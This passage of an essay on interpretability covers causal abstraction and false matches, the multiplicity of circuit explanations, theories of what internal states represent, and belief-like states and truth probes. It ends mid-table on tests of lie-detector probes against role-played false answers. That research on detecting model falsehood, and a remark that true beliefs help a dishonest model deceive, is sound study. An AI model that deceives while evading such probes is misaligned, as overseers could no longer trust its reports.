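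These results do not quite show that any algorithm can be mapped onto any network. For the same-or-different task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. No mapping they trained got much above 50% accuracy, probably because the mappings were still not flexible enough. More importantly, the mappings for the sentences worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names were absent from training.

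In the largest Pythia model, a powerful nonlinear mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. A linear mapping improved roughly as the model did and approached perfection only at the end, which is what we would hope for from a test of what a model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal reason to prefer linear mappings, and they note that a linear mapping sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did.

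### False matches with linear mappings

The theorem doesn't apply when the mapping is restricted to linear functions, but some false matches can still occur. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one can arise. One of the paper's two tasks is two-digit addition, with an algorithm that has a variable for whether to carry a one. If we run the model on 27 + 64, which carries, and copy in the variable from 18 + 11, which doesn't, the output should change from 91 to 81.

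We can construct a false match with two coordinates. Let g be 1 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more and −1 otherwise, and suppose the network never uses g, because it works out the carry somewhere else. Let s be a coordinate that is normally 0, and suppose later layers add ten to the answer when s is 1 and subtract ten when s is −1. Now change coordinates to

u = g and v = s − g/2.

This change is linear and invertible. For 27 + 64, g is 1 and s is 0, so u = 1 and v = −1/2. For 18 + 11, u = −1. If we copy this value of u into the first run and leave v unchanged, converting back gives g = −1 and s = v + g/2 = −1, so the network subtracts ten and outputs 81. The reverse swap adds ten, and a swap between two sums that both carry changes nothing. In every swap, u behaves exactly like the carry variable, although the network never used it to add.

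The result was similar in Llama 3.1 8B. No rotation isolated a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates did. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted those two coordinates, the model's accuracy on these sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need them to carry, but it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

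A rotation is safer, but it can still produce a false match under stricter conditions. One way to check is to see whether the direction that separates the inputs overlaps with the direction that changes the output. The two overlapped when a model matched verbs to singular or plural subjects, a task it does perform, but they were perpendicular in the false match for addition. Intervention accuracy is therefore necessary evidence that a network carries out an algorithm, but it needs support from other tests, such as deleting the supposed variable.

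### Counting the explanations of a small network

A successful test shows that an algorithm fits, but not how many others would also fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

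They began by deleting units and connections in every possible way, and found 85 circuits (parts of the network that connect inputs to output) that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to read every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where interchange interventions matched them perfectly. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

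The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

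Many explanations will fit these networks because XOR has only four possible inputs. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A language model has to do far more with its activations, which may rule out many more explanations, but its size also provides more places to look for them. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

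### Whether the explanations conflict

Two explanations can differ without contradicting each other. Méloux and colleagues accept that scientists often describe one thing at several levels of detail, and they tried to rule out such differences by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the method of simplification. With these fixed, they call two explanations incompatible if the explanations describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible by this standard, but some of the examples they list in full seem to conflict less when examined closely.

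In another of their XOR networks, 4 of 56 candidate formulas matched. Two of these were "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". Both can use the same two units, and they differ only in notation, that is, in which value of each unit we call 1 and which we call 0.

Other readings differ because a logic gate has only two values while a unit has many. In one circuit from the same network, a first-layer unit's activation falls as more inputs are on. To read the unit as a gate, we have to split its range of activations in two, and there are two places to split it.

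| Inputs that are on | Activation of the unit | Gate if we cut near 0 | Gate if we cut at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Above 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between 0 and 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Just below 0 or lower | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting reading | | "Not both" | "Neither" |

The two gates are different, but both roughly describe a unit that tracks how many inputs are on. Someone who allowed variables with three values could describe the count directly, without choosing between the gates. Specifying the method of simplification did not completely fix the grain, because the method left open where to set the threshold.

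A label such as "OR" may also go beyond the evidence. In some readings of the same circuit, a second-layer unit can count as the OR of two first-layer units or as a copy of the first one. These labels differ only when the first unit is 0 and the second is 1. Under those readings, that combination never occurs in normal use, because it would require the circuit's two inputs to be both on and both off at once. The two labels do conflict, but an experimenter might settle the matter by intervening to force the combination and seeing which label, if either, is right.

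A circuit that still computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed is sufficient for the task, but this doesn't show that the intact network relies on it. Several parts of a network can each be sufficient, so even if all 85 circuits can compute XOR, they can't all be "the circuit" that computes it. Méloux and colleagues cite several well-known papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task without testing whether there is only one.

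The lists cover only a few of the 114,230 readings that Méloux and colleagues found for this second network, and some of the others may still contradict each other about the same causes. But the totals lump together differences in notation, level of detail and evidence, so they overstate how many rival accounts a network has.

### The case for limiting the mapping

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that nobody should have allowed arbitrary mappings. A variable that a linear mapping can isolate, like a property that a linear probe can read, is easy for the next layer to use. Also, as of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a variable that required a nonlinear mapping.

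Small networks do provide examples, however. Geiger and colleagues cite recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, that learned to repeat lists of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the list as a size, with a different order of magnitude for each position. An analyst who allowed only linear mappings would have missed this method. The assumption of linearity is well supported for many networks but can be wrong for a particular one.

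Another possible limit is to allow only simple mappings, because a complicated one could contain the algorithm itself instead of relying on the network to carry it out. This is a good reason to reject mappings like those in the theorem, but a weaker one for choosing between explanations of similar complexity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more unit, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

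The strongest limit is generalisation to new inputs. Suppose a child does well at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. We would then expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down, since only the objects have changed. If the child fails, the internal state we identified with B₂ represents, at best, sameness among faces. Similarly, a mapping that works for a language model with names it has never seen is probably based on something the model does with names in general. Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on unfamiliar names, and it failed to generalise.

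Geiger and colleagues also cite research on language models in which variables located by linear mappings helped to predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed. They conclude that the permissive definition of implementation is acceptable as a minimum, but that many true claims of implementation explain very little.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a stronger position. They argue that a network can handle new data only if it has learned regularities in its training data, and that these regularities form a structure inside the network. An explanation can therefore be right or wrong about this structure, as well as about the network's outputs. They call the ideal explanation the network's "ur-explanation" and hold that it is unique. An actual explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the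 network's activations layer by layer.

The argument gives a good reason to expect structure in networks that generalise, but not in networks with random weights. It gives a weaker reason to expect a single description of that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the regularities to those of a swinging pendulum, whose position follows from an equation and a starting point. But physicists can describe a pendulum with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention as theories that posit different quantities and make the same predictions.

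Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness also needs a mapping between activations and the steps of an explanation. A step such as "the first pair matches" is true or false, while the activation at a layer is a list of numbers, so we can't compare them until someone decides which activations count as "true". Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals, and they quote Dmitry Vaintrob with approval: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Their view is therefore compatible with a frame of reference, as long as explanations can still be wrong within that frame.

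### Stating the limit as part of the claim

Limiting which mappings are allowed makes a claim about an algorithm worth testing, but the claim still depends on a frame of reference. "The network compares each pair and then compares the results" leaves out the permitted mappings, the inputs and the required accuracy. A claim that includes them would be something like "under a rotation of layer 1, swapping two coordinates gives the algorithm's answer in 98% of cases, including cases with objects absent from training". This claim could easily have been false. If it is true, somebody who prefers nonlinear mappings has to accept it, even if they can also find a mapping for another algorithm.

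A limit can be well justified without being absolute, just as a speeding law has good reason to measure speed relative to the road. Requiring a mapping to generalise is the least arbitrary of the limits, because nobody can make a mapping work on unseen names by choosing to. But someone still has to decide which new inputs matter. Names from another language, misspelled names and company names are all new, and a mapping may work for some and not others.

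The right limit also depends on what the explanation is for. A mapping that works only on familiar names, however accurate, doesn't help anyone predict how a model will handle unfamiliar ones. But if the aim is only to control one fixed network on one fixed set of inputs, even a contrived mapping does that, and Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer.

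## What gives an internal state its content

A claim can specify its coordinates, its reader and its algorithm and still leave open what a state is about. For example, a model that accepts photographs and text might have a direction in its activations that is active on photographs of cats, on the word "cat", and on sentences such as "It purred and went back to sleep on the keyboard". A linear probe can read this "cat state", and deleting it stops the model from mentioning cats. But when the model receives a dark photograph of a raccoon, the cat state also becomes active, and the model writes "A cat by the bins".

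Most people would say that the model mistook a raccoon for a cat, which assumes that the model's cat state is about cats. If the state is instead about a certain look, it was correct, because the raccoon had that look. It was also correct if it is about the word "cat", because the model went on to write that word.

### Four theories, one cat state

Most philosophical theories of content rely on one or more of four things, and these give different answers about the raccoon.

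| What fixes the content | What the cat state is about | Was it wrong about the raccoon? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Its best correlate, which is a set of pixel patterns and words | No |
| Causal role | Cats, if the model's inputs and outputs already concern the world; otherwise pixels or tokens | Only if it is about cats |
| Structural resemblance | Anything with the right relations to its neighbours, including cats and the word "cat" | Undecided |
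| Function, from selection or training | Whatever it helped the model by tracking | Yes, if that was cats |

Correlation is the closest of these to what a probe measures. Suppose we show the model 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of cats, and the cat state is active on all the cats and on two raccoons. The state carries 0.45 bits of mutual information about whether a photograph shows a cat. But it carries 0.48 bits about whether the photograph contains one of the pixel patterns that activate it, the most it could carry about anything. Such a set of patterns always exists, because photographs reach the model only as pixels. If a state's content is whatever it correlates with best, then every state in the model is about the model's inputs. The same argument applies to tokens in a model that takes only text.

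The description "a cat, or a raccoon in poor light" also scores 0.48 bits if those two were the only dark photographs of raccoons. Under that description, the cat state represented the raccoon correctly, and we can extend the description to include anything else that activates the state. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to solve this problem by asking which correlations depend on which. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain his answer with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule can make people think "zebra", but only because zebras do. Likewise, the raccoon activates the cat state only because cats do, so raccoons are not part of its content. But the same reasoning seems to exclude cats, because they activate the state only by producing cat-like pixels, and those pixels would activate it even if no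 cat had been near the camera. A defender of Fodor can reply that the state also responds to the word "cat" and to a sentence about purring, which have little in common with a photograph of a cat except their connection to cats.

Some critics object that a model trained only on text has no causal connection to cats. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model's activations. They also point out that a barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since falling air pressure causes both.

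If content comes from causal role, a state's content depends on what the state does in the network's algorithm. In the same-or-different task, Geiger and colleagues take the variable B₂ to represent that two faces match, because of its place between the inputs and the answer. But they first assume that the inputs stand for faces and the output for "yes" or "no". Causal role can give an internal state content only if the inputs and outputs already have content, which has to come from something else. The cat state is plausibly about cats if it connects a scene to a description of that scene, but if it connects pixels to tokens, it could be about either.

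On the structural theory, a state represents as a map does, through relations to other states that match relations in the world. The cat state may be closer to the dog state than to the lorry state, as cats are more like dogs than like lorries. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, the model could also answer for south and west. It could also do this in rotated grids, where the directions no longer had their ordinary meanings. This is good evidence that the model had a structure for directions, but the same structure evidently fits more than one choice of which direction is "north". As Goldstein and Levinstein note, several sets of properties can share one pattern of relations. For example, cats are like dogs,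 and people use the word "cat" much as they use the word "dog", so the closeness of the cat and dog states could match either similarity.

Theories based on function start from the idea of function in biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is its function. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a rock and a thermometer. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it. Unlike information, which is always true, a representation can be false. If the function of the cat state is to track cats, it malfunctioned on the raccoon.

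Functions can be ambiguous as well. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and it evolved because it helped them catch flies. The philosopher Karen Neander held that it represents small, dark, moving things, while others would say that it represents flies or food. All of these were usually present when the state helped a toad eat, so the toad's evolutionary history doesn't clearly favour one of them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) mentions this worry that behaviour and evolutionary history may not be enough to settle what a state represents.

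Function also depends on the past. In a well-known thought experiment, an exact copy of a living person forms by chance in a swamp. The copy behaves like the original but has no history of selection, so on the standard theory its states have no content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as a difficulty for theories based on evolution, which are also hard to apply to language models because those did not evolve biologically. Counting training as a kind of selection helps with language models but not with the copy. If someone typed in random weights that happened to match a trained model's exactly, every probe and intervention would give the same results on both, yet under such a theory only the trained model's states would have content. Accepting a theory of this kind therefore means including the model's history in the frame of reference.

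### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes a more practical approach. Instead of choosing a theory, Harding collects conditions that many philosophers accept and looks for ways to test them. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, relative to a task, if

- the activations carry information about the property;
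- the system uses that information to perform the task;
- it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

The cat state meets the condition on information, but almost anything would. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A condition on use should exclude the ink from the map's content. A traveller who turns left because the map shows a street on the left is using its information about streets, whereas someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is not using its information at all.

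Deleting the cat state, or adding it where there is no cat, tests whether the model uses it. In the example, deleting the state stops the model from mentioning cats, so the state passes. But this test can't distinguish between using information about cats and using information about cat-like pixels, because intervening on the state changes the model's response to both. To separate them, we need to vary the input, for example with a cat that has lost its fur or a cushion with a cat printed on it. Even then, we need a theory of content to determine whether responding to the cushion is an error.

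The condition on misrepresentation is the most controversial. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) treats the possibility of error as inherent in representation, and Harding includes the condition because people want to explain failures as well as successes. Harding's example is a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state can represent a noun as a verb. To test it, we could change the state so that later layers treat the word as a noun, then check whether the model accepts the sentence.

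For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This usually makes the system do worse at its task, so the task provides the standard for correctness. We still have to choose which errors count as misrepresentation. The early layers may wrongly produce the cat state because they malfunctioned, or because they worked normally on a photograph much darker than any in training. Harding notes that some theorists would count only the first case as misrepresentation.

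Geiger and colleagues find a deeper difficulty. Suppose a network carries out the same-or-different algorithm perfectly, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. We could say that it misrepresents this pair. We could also write a second algorithm that includes this exception, and the network would carry it out without error. By the test of causal abstraction, the second algorithm fits better. To say that the network made a mistake, we need a reason to prefer the first. The first algorithm might be simpler and a better basis for predictions, or the larger system might treat the output as an error and tend to correct it.

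Baker and colleagues describe another source of error, which depends on the reader. If we count only linearly readable information as usable, even the best linear reader will sometimes be wrong, and we may call those errors misrepresentations. A more powerful reader might make no errors on the same activations.

Yetman's own conditions require that using the information should enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. They do not mention misrepresentation. Yetman also rejects tying representation to success, because someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map.

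### A mistake by whose standard?

The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, between speakers named John and Steve, turns the philosophical problem into a criticism of interpretability. The argument runs as follows:

1. Interpretability methods mostly identify what a state represents by finding what activates it.
2. If so, anything that activates the state is part of its content. A "horse" state that responds to a cow at night represents "horse, or cow at night".
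3. Such a state can never be wrong, whereas real representations can be.
4. To call the state wrong, we need a standard for what it should respond to, and correlations don't supply one.

Steve adds that we supply the standard of correctness for an image classifier, because we wanted it to pick out cats. The same may be true of a language model that writes "the earth is flat". We call the sentence false by the standard we would apply to an encyclopedia. But if the model's task is to predict the next token, and the text comes from a forum of people who believe in a flat earth, "flat" may be an excellent prediction, and so not an error by what Steve calls the model's "own lights".

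Suppose a network has a state that represents horses but sometimes activates by mistake. A researcher who looks at what activates it will find horses, a few cows and some odd shadows, and may conclude that it has several unrelated meanings. More data of the same kind won't show whether the state has several meanings or one meaning and some errors.

Commenters on the dialogue offered several replies. One was that we don't need a notion of purpose. On this view, the horse state is mistaken about the cow if it leads to bad predictions, such as what a torch would reveal. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse and sees a cow, the prediction was wrong. If the observer gives equal odds to brown fur and to black and white patches, perhaps the state does mean "horse, or cow at night".

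We can try this test on the cat state by asking the model what the animal's tail looks like. If it describes a plain tail and the raccoon's is ringed, the model has made an error however we label the state. But the test needs predictions that already have content, and "plain tail" might itself be about tails or about what people write when they describe cats. A text predictor's most basic predictions are about tokens. The standard for those is clear, but "flat" was correct by that standard.

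Another commenter suggested that the researcher's labels are at fault. If we allow "looks like a horse at night" as a label, the state fits it without error. That may well be the right description of a state in an early layer. But if we described every state this way, we would give up the idea that any state is about horses, since we could always replace an error with a true description of how things looked.

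The measurement may also be wrong. One commenter pointed out that a sparse autoencoder's latent may respond to raccoons because of the autoencoder's loss function, even though the network's own cat detector does not. Later layers might also correct an earlier detector's errors. A researcher should rule out these explanations before concluding that the model as a whole makes a mistake.

Another reply is that a representation can be partly right. Someone who sees a cow and thinks "horse" is wrong about the species but right that a horse-like thing is there, and this may be enough to make the thought about that cow. This explains how a mistaken thought can be about something, but not what makes "horse" the mistaken part.

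### Training as the standard

In the dialogue, John suggests looking at what training optimised a state to do, although he does not claim that this is the right theory. Nicholas Shea, whose account Harding uses as an example, has a more general version. On Shea's account, internal states have relations to the world that a system can exploit, such as correlation or structural correspondence, and they get their content by serving a task or function. Evolution or learning can establish these functions.

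For the raccoon, training can supply a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's later opinion. Suppose the training data included a similar photograph with the caption "A raccoon by the bins", and the model gave "raccoon" a probability of 1/16. The loss on that word would be 4 bits, and gradient descent would change the weights to reduce it. The cat state's activity would have raised the loss on this photograph, while lowering it on thousands of photographs of cats.

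The standard depends on the accuracy of the captions. If the caption writers had called every raccoon in the dark a cat, training would have rewarded the state for responding to raccoons, and its function might be to track what people call cats. A similar difficulty arises for a model trained only on text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that it is hard to find a function involving the world in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict missing words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that later training may supply one, because it pushes the model toward outputs that agree with the facts. As Harding points out, the stages of training have different objectives, so a claim about a state's function has to specify the stage.

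Goldstein and Levinstein argue that prediction may be enough, since representing the world can be a means to predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics helps to predict the words of a physics textbook. The comparison with the heart supports their argument, because pumping is the heart's function even though natural selection favoured it only for helping animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, training rewards only prediction, but a state may have the function of tracking cats if it improved predictions by tracking them. Showing that it did so requires evidence, because the state might have improved predictions just as much by tracking patterns in text about cats.

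One commenter on the dialogue objected that past selection can't settle the case of the cow at night. If none of the observer's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. The commenter proposed looking to the future. If a friend says, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns", and the observer's horse state then stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response would be an error on this view. For a language model, whose weights normally stay fixed in use, this would make content depend on whether the developer retrains it. Two identical copies would represent different things today if the developer corrected only one of them next month.

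Another commenter asked whether training selects single states. Training acts on the loss of the whole network, which could recognise objects perfectly with states such as "horse, or cow at night, or submarine", as long as other states distinguished these cases. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, and hearts still have functions, but we know what a heart contributes. Somebody would have to show what a direction in a network contributes, perhaps by deleting it at various points in training and recording which examples the model then predicts less well.

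### Maps and their users

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, starts from scientific models and city maps, which represent things for the people who use them. Similarity to Lisbon can't make something a map of Lisbon, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still one. The user's intention isn't enough either. A tourist who tries to get around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing it, and doesn't turn it into a bad map of Brussels. Ruyant concludes that a map represents whatever the norms of appropriate use allow people to draw conclusions about. These norms can be set by the map's makers, by institutions or by established practice.

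Suppose a language model continues "Venus is a" with "planet". The output might represent a kind of astronomical object or an English word, and Ruyant argues that it represents the word. One reason is that some tokens are only parts of words, such as "und", "es" and "ired" for "undesired", and these don't stand for parts of the world. Another is that developers train these models on texts and call them models of language. On this view, a language model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate, and a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction about how such a conversation would go. A false answer therefore doesn't misrepresent the world, because the model doesn't represent the world directly.

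These reasons, which Ruyant admits are debatable, vary in strength. Even if a word fragment represents nothing by itself, the activation at the last fragment may represent whatever the whole word does. A model trained on texts can still represent the world, just as a barometer can represent a storm by measuring air pressure. If norms of use determine what a model's answers are about, developers who train it to be accurate and users who rely on it for facts may already have established a norm that its answers are about the world. Ruyant regards such use as misuse that vendors encourage, but it is hard to say when widespread misuse becomes an established practice.

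Ruyant's question also differs from Harding's. A map needs a user because no part of it uses the rest, whereas a network's later layers use the states in earlier ones whether or not anyone knows about them. The Othello network used its representation of the board before anyone had found it, and no norm required researchers to interpret those activations as discs. So the model as a whole might represent appropriate captions for its users, while the cat state represents cats for the later layers.

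### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan takes a position between these views in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014). For Egan, a computational theory describes a mechanism as computing a mathematical function. An early stage of vision, for example, might compute a particular function of the light intensities across the retina. This description holds in any environment. When scientists say that the stage represents edges, they add a gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain. The right gloss depends on that ability and on the environment. If the same values occurred with shadows instead of edges, "edges" would be the wrong gloss, although the mathematics would not change.

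The mathematical description of the cat state would give its strength as a function of the pixels and tokens, and its effect on later activations. "Cats" is a good gloss for explaining why the captions are usually right, and "cat-like pixels" is better for explaining what happened with the raccoon. On this view the theories of content don't have to conflict, since each describes a real relation between the state and something else, and our interests determine which one we call its content.

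Critics object that content seems to explain things, whereas a gloss only makes an explanation easier to follow. The model's captions are usually right because the cat state tends to be active when there is a cat. That tendency is a fact about the model and its surroundings, and it doesn't depend on a theorist's interests. Egan can accept this and reply that the state's correlation with pixels is also a fact, so neither correlation alone makes "cats" the content. This reply is weaker against Shea, who holds that a history of learning can favour one relation over the others independently of any theorist.

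Mathematical content may need explaining as well, because something has to make a given voltage in a computer chip stand for 0.4. For an artificial network, the chip's engineers decided which voltage stands for which number, but nobody designed the brain. Also, if all content were a gloss, a theorist's thoughts would need a second theorist to interpret them, whose thoughts would need a third, and so on. Egan avoids this regress by applying the account only to the states that computational theories describe, so some other theory has to explain the content of the theorist's thoughts.

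Calling content a gloss does not make every gloss equally good. An engineer who wants to protect the model against doctored photographs should prefer the gloss "cat-like pixels", because someone who thinks the state is about cats will not expect it to respond to a cushion.

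## What it takes to say that a model believes something

A state can be about cats without being a belief about cats. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts of killing and humans are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if a system represents a complete statement, it might not believe it. It might want the statement to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. For example, someone who reads "If the cup is red, it belongs to Ben" can represent the cup as red without believing that it is.

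A belief differs from these other states in that it guides action and fits with other beliefs. People who believe that the cup is red will pick it up when someone asks for the red one, and they will deny that it is blue. A probe that reads "red" from an activation does not test for either of these roles.

### Patterns that are real but easy to miss

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can predict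 in this way that it will protect its queen.

Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs, whatever is inside it. This seems to make beliefs depend on who is predicting, and in "Real Patterns" (1991) he tried to show that it doesn't. One of his examples is a picture of black and white stripes with some dots the wrong colour. Listing 900 dots one by one takes 900 bits. If a random 1% are wrong, we can instead give a short rule for the stripes and list the errors in about 73 bits. If 25% are wrong, the errors take about 730 bits. If 50% are wrong, they take the full 900, so the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. That description exists whether or not anyone notices it, although only someone who looks for stripes will find it.

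In the same way, "the model knows that Paris is the capital of France" can stand in for a long list of possible outputs, with a few errors. But two people can describe one noisy picture by different patterns, each with its own errors and each shorter than a full list of the pixels. Dennett accepted that two interpreters might likewise attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact determining which beliefs the person really had.

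### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers wants interpretability research to identify propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The idea comes from a philosophical project of the 1970s called radical interpretation. David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man named Karl believes, wants and means if we knew every physical fact about him. Donald Davidson, who gave the project its name, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. Chalmers places Dennett in the same tradition.

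Researchers have nearly all the facts about a neural network's computation, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a person's brain. Chalmers therefore proposes a computational version of Lewis's problem, in which the task is to work out a system's attitudes from the facts about its computation and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, such as "Paris is in France or pigs can fly". He suggests logging only the most important attitudes, or only those active at the time. He expects a network's active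 judgments to be in its activations, and its standing beliefs, which persist when they are not active, to be in its weights.

Current methods are far from this goal. One method edits a model's weights so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also tells people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had acquired a new belief. But it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the apparent belief works in only one direction. Probes need a separate set of labels for nearly every statement, and sparse autoencoders find concepts more readily than whole statements. A model's written reasoning is made of sentences, but these can describe inaccurately how the model reached its answer.

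Chalmers wants this research to go ahead without waiting for philosophers to agree on whether AI systems have minds. He defines "generalized" attitudes that require no mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. He accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than a description of its attitudes. He thinks describing attitudes is still useful because it gives reasons for what the system does and covers many cases that look different at the level of the algorithm.

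### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for something more specific, an internal mark that a model gives to sentences it treats as true and then uses to decide what to write. They propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy. What we read from the state should mostly be true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
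- Coherence. The readings should fit together. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity. The same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use. The model should use the state as a belief when it produces its output. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain.

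Herrmann and Levinstein defend the accuracy requirement, even though people can have false beliefs, by comparing a model to a speaker of an unknown language. We have to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before we can discover any mistakes. They acknowledge that a model trained on misleading data might reasonably have false beliefs, but they think reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

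None of the criteria is enough alone. Accuracy can't distinguish "true" from "true and easy to check online", because test sentences have to be about settled facts, where the two coincide. Coherence can't rule out "what most Westerners believe", which can be about as coherent as what the model believes. Use is the hardest to test, because we can't tell what a belief should make a model do without knowing the model's aims. True beliefs help an honest model inform people, but they also help a dishonest model deceive them.

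Uniformity is the criterion furthest from Dennett's view, since he did not require belief to have any particular internal form. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because a state would be of little use to researchers if they needed a new method to detect it in every subject. They say that a model might track the truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. They also expect the standard for uniformity to change as methods improve, so the available methods are part of the frame of reference.

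### Truth probes, from negation to role-play

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". Herrmann and Levinstein then added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

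*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a later finding by Bürger and colleagues that suggests why. Language models seem to have one direction for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. In a simplified version, let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. The general direction carries t and the other carries t × p. If no training sentence contains "not", p is always +1 and the two are equal, so a probe can't distinguish them. On negated sentences, t × p is −t, so a probe that relies only on the second direction will get every one wrong. A probe that adds the two equally will get t − t = 0 whether the negated sentence is true or false. Training on both kinds of sentence makes the general direction the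 reliable one.

Negation is therefore a less serious problem for newer probes, but role-play is still difficult. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three language models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who would get them wrong, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. It then tested probes from earlier research by measuring how often a random true answer scored higher than a random false one. On this measure, 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false answer scored higher than every true one.

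Most probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that produced it. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could do well just by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also put both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. In a further test, they asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", the correct sum in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", a wrong sum in the right brackets. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

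| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Right sum, wrong brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
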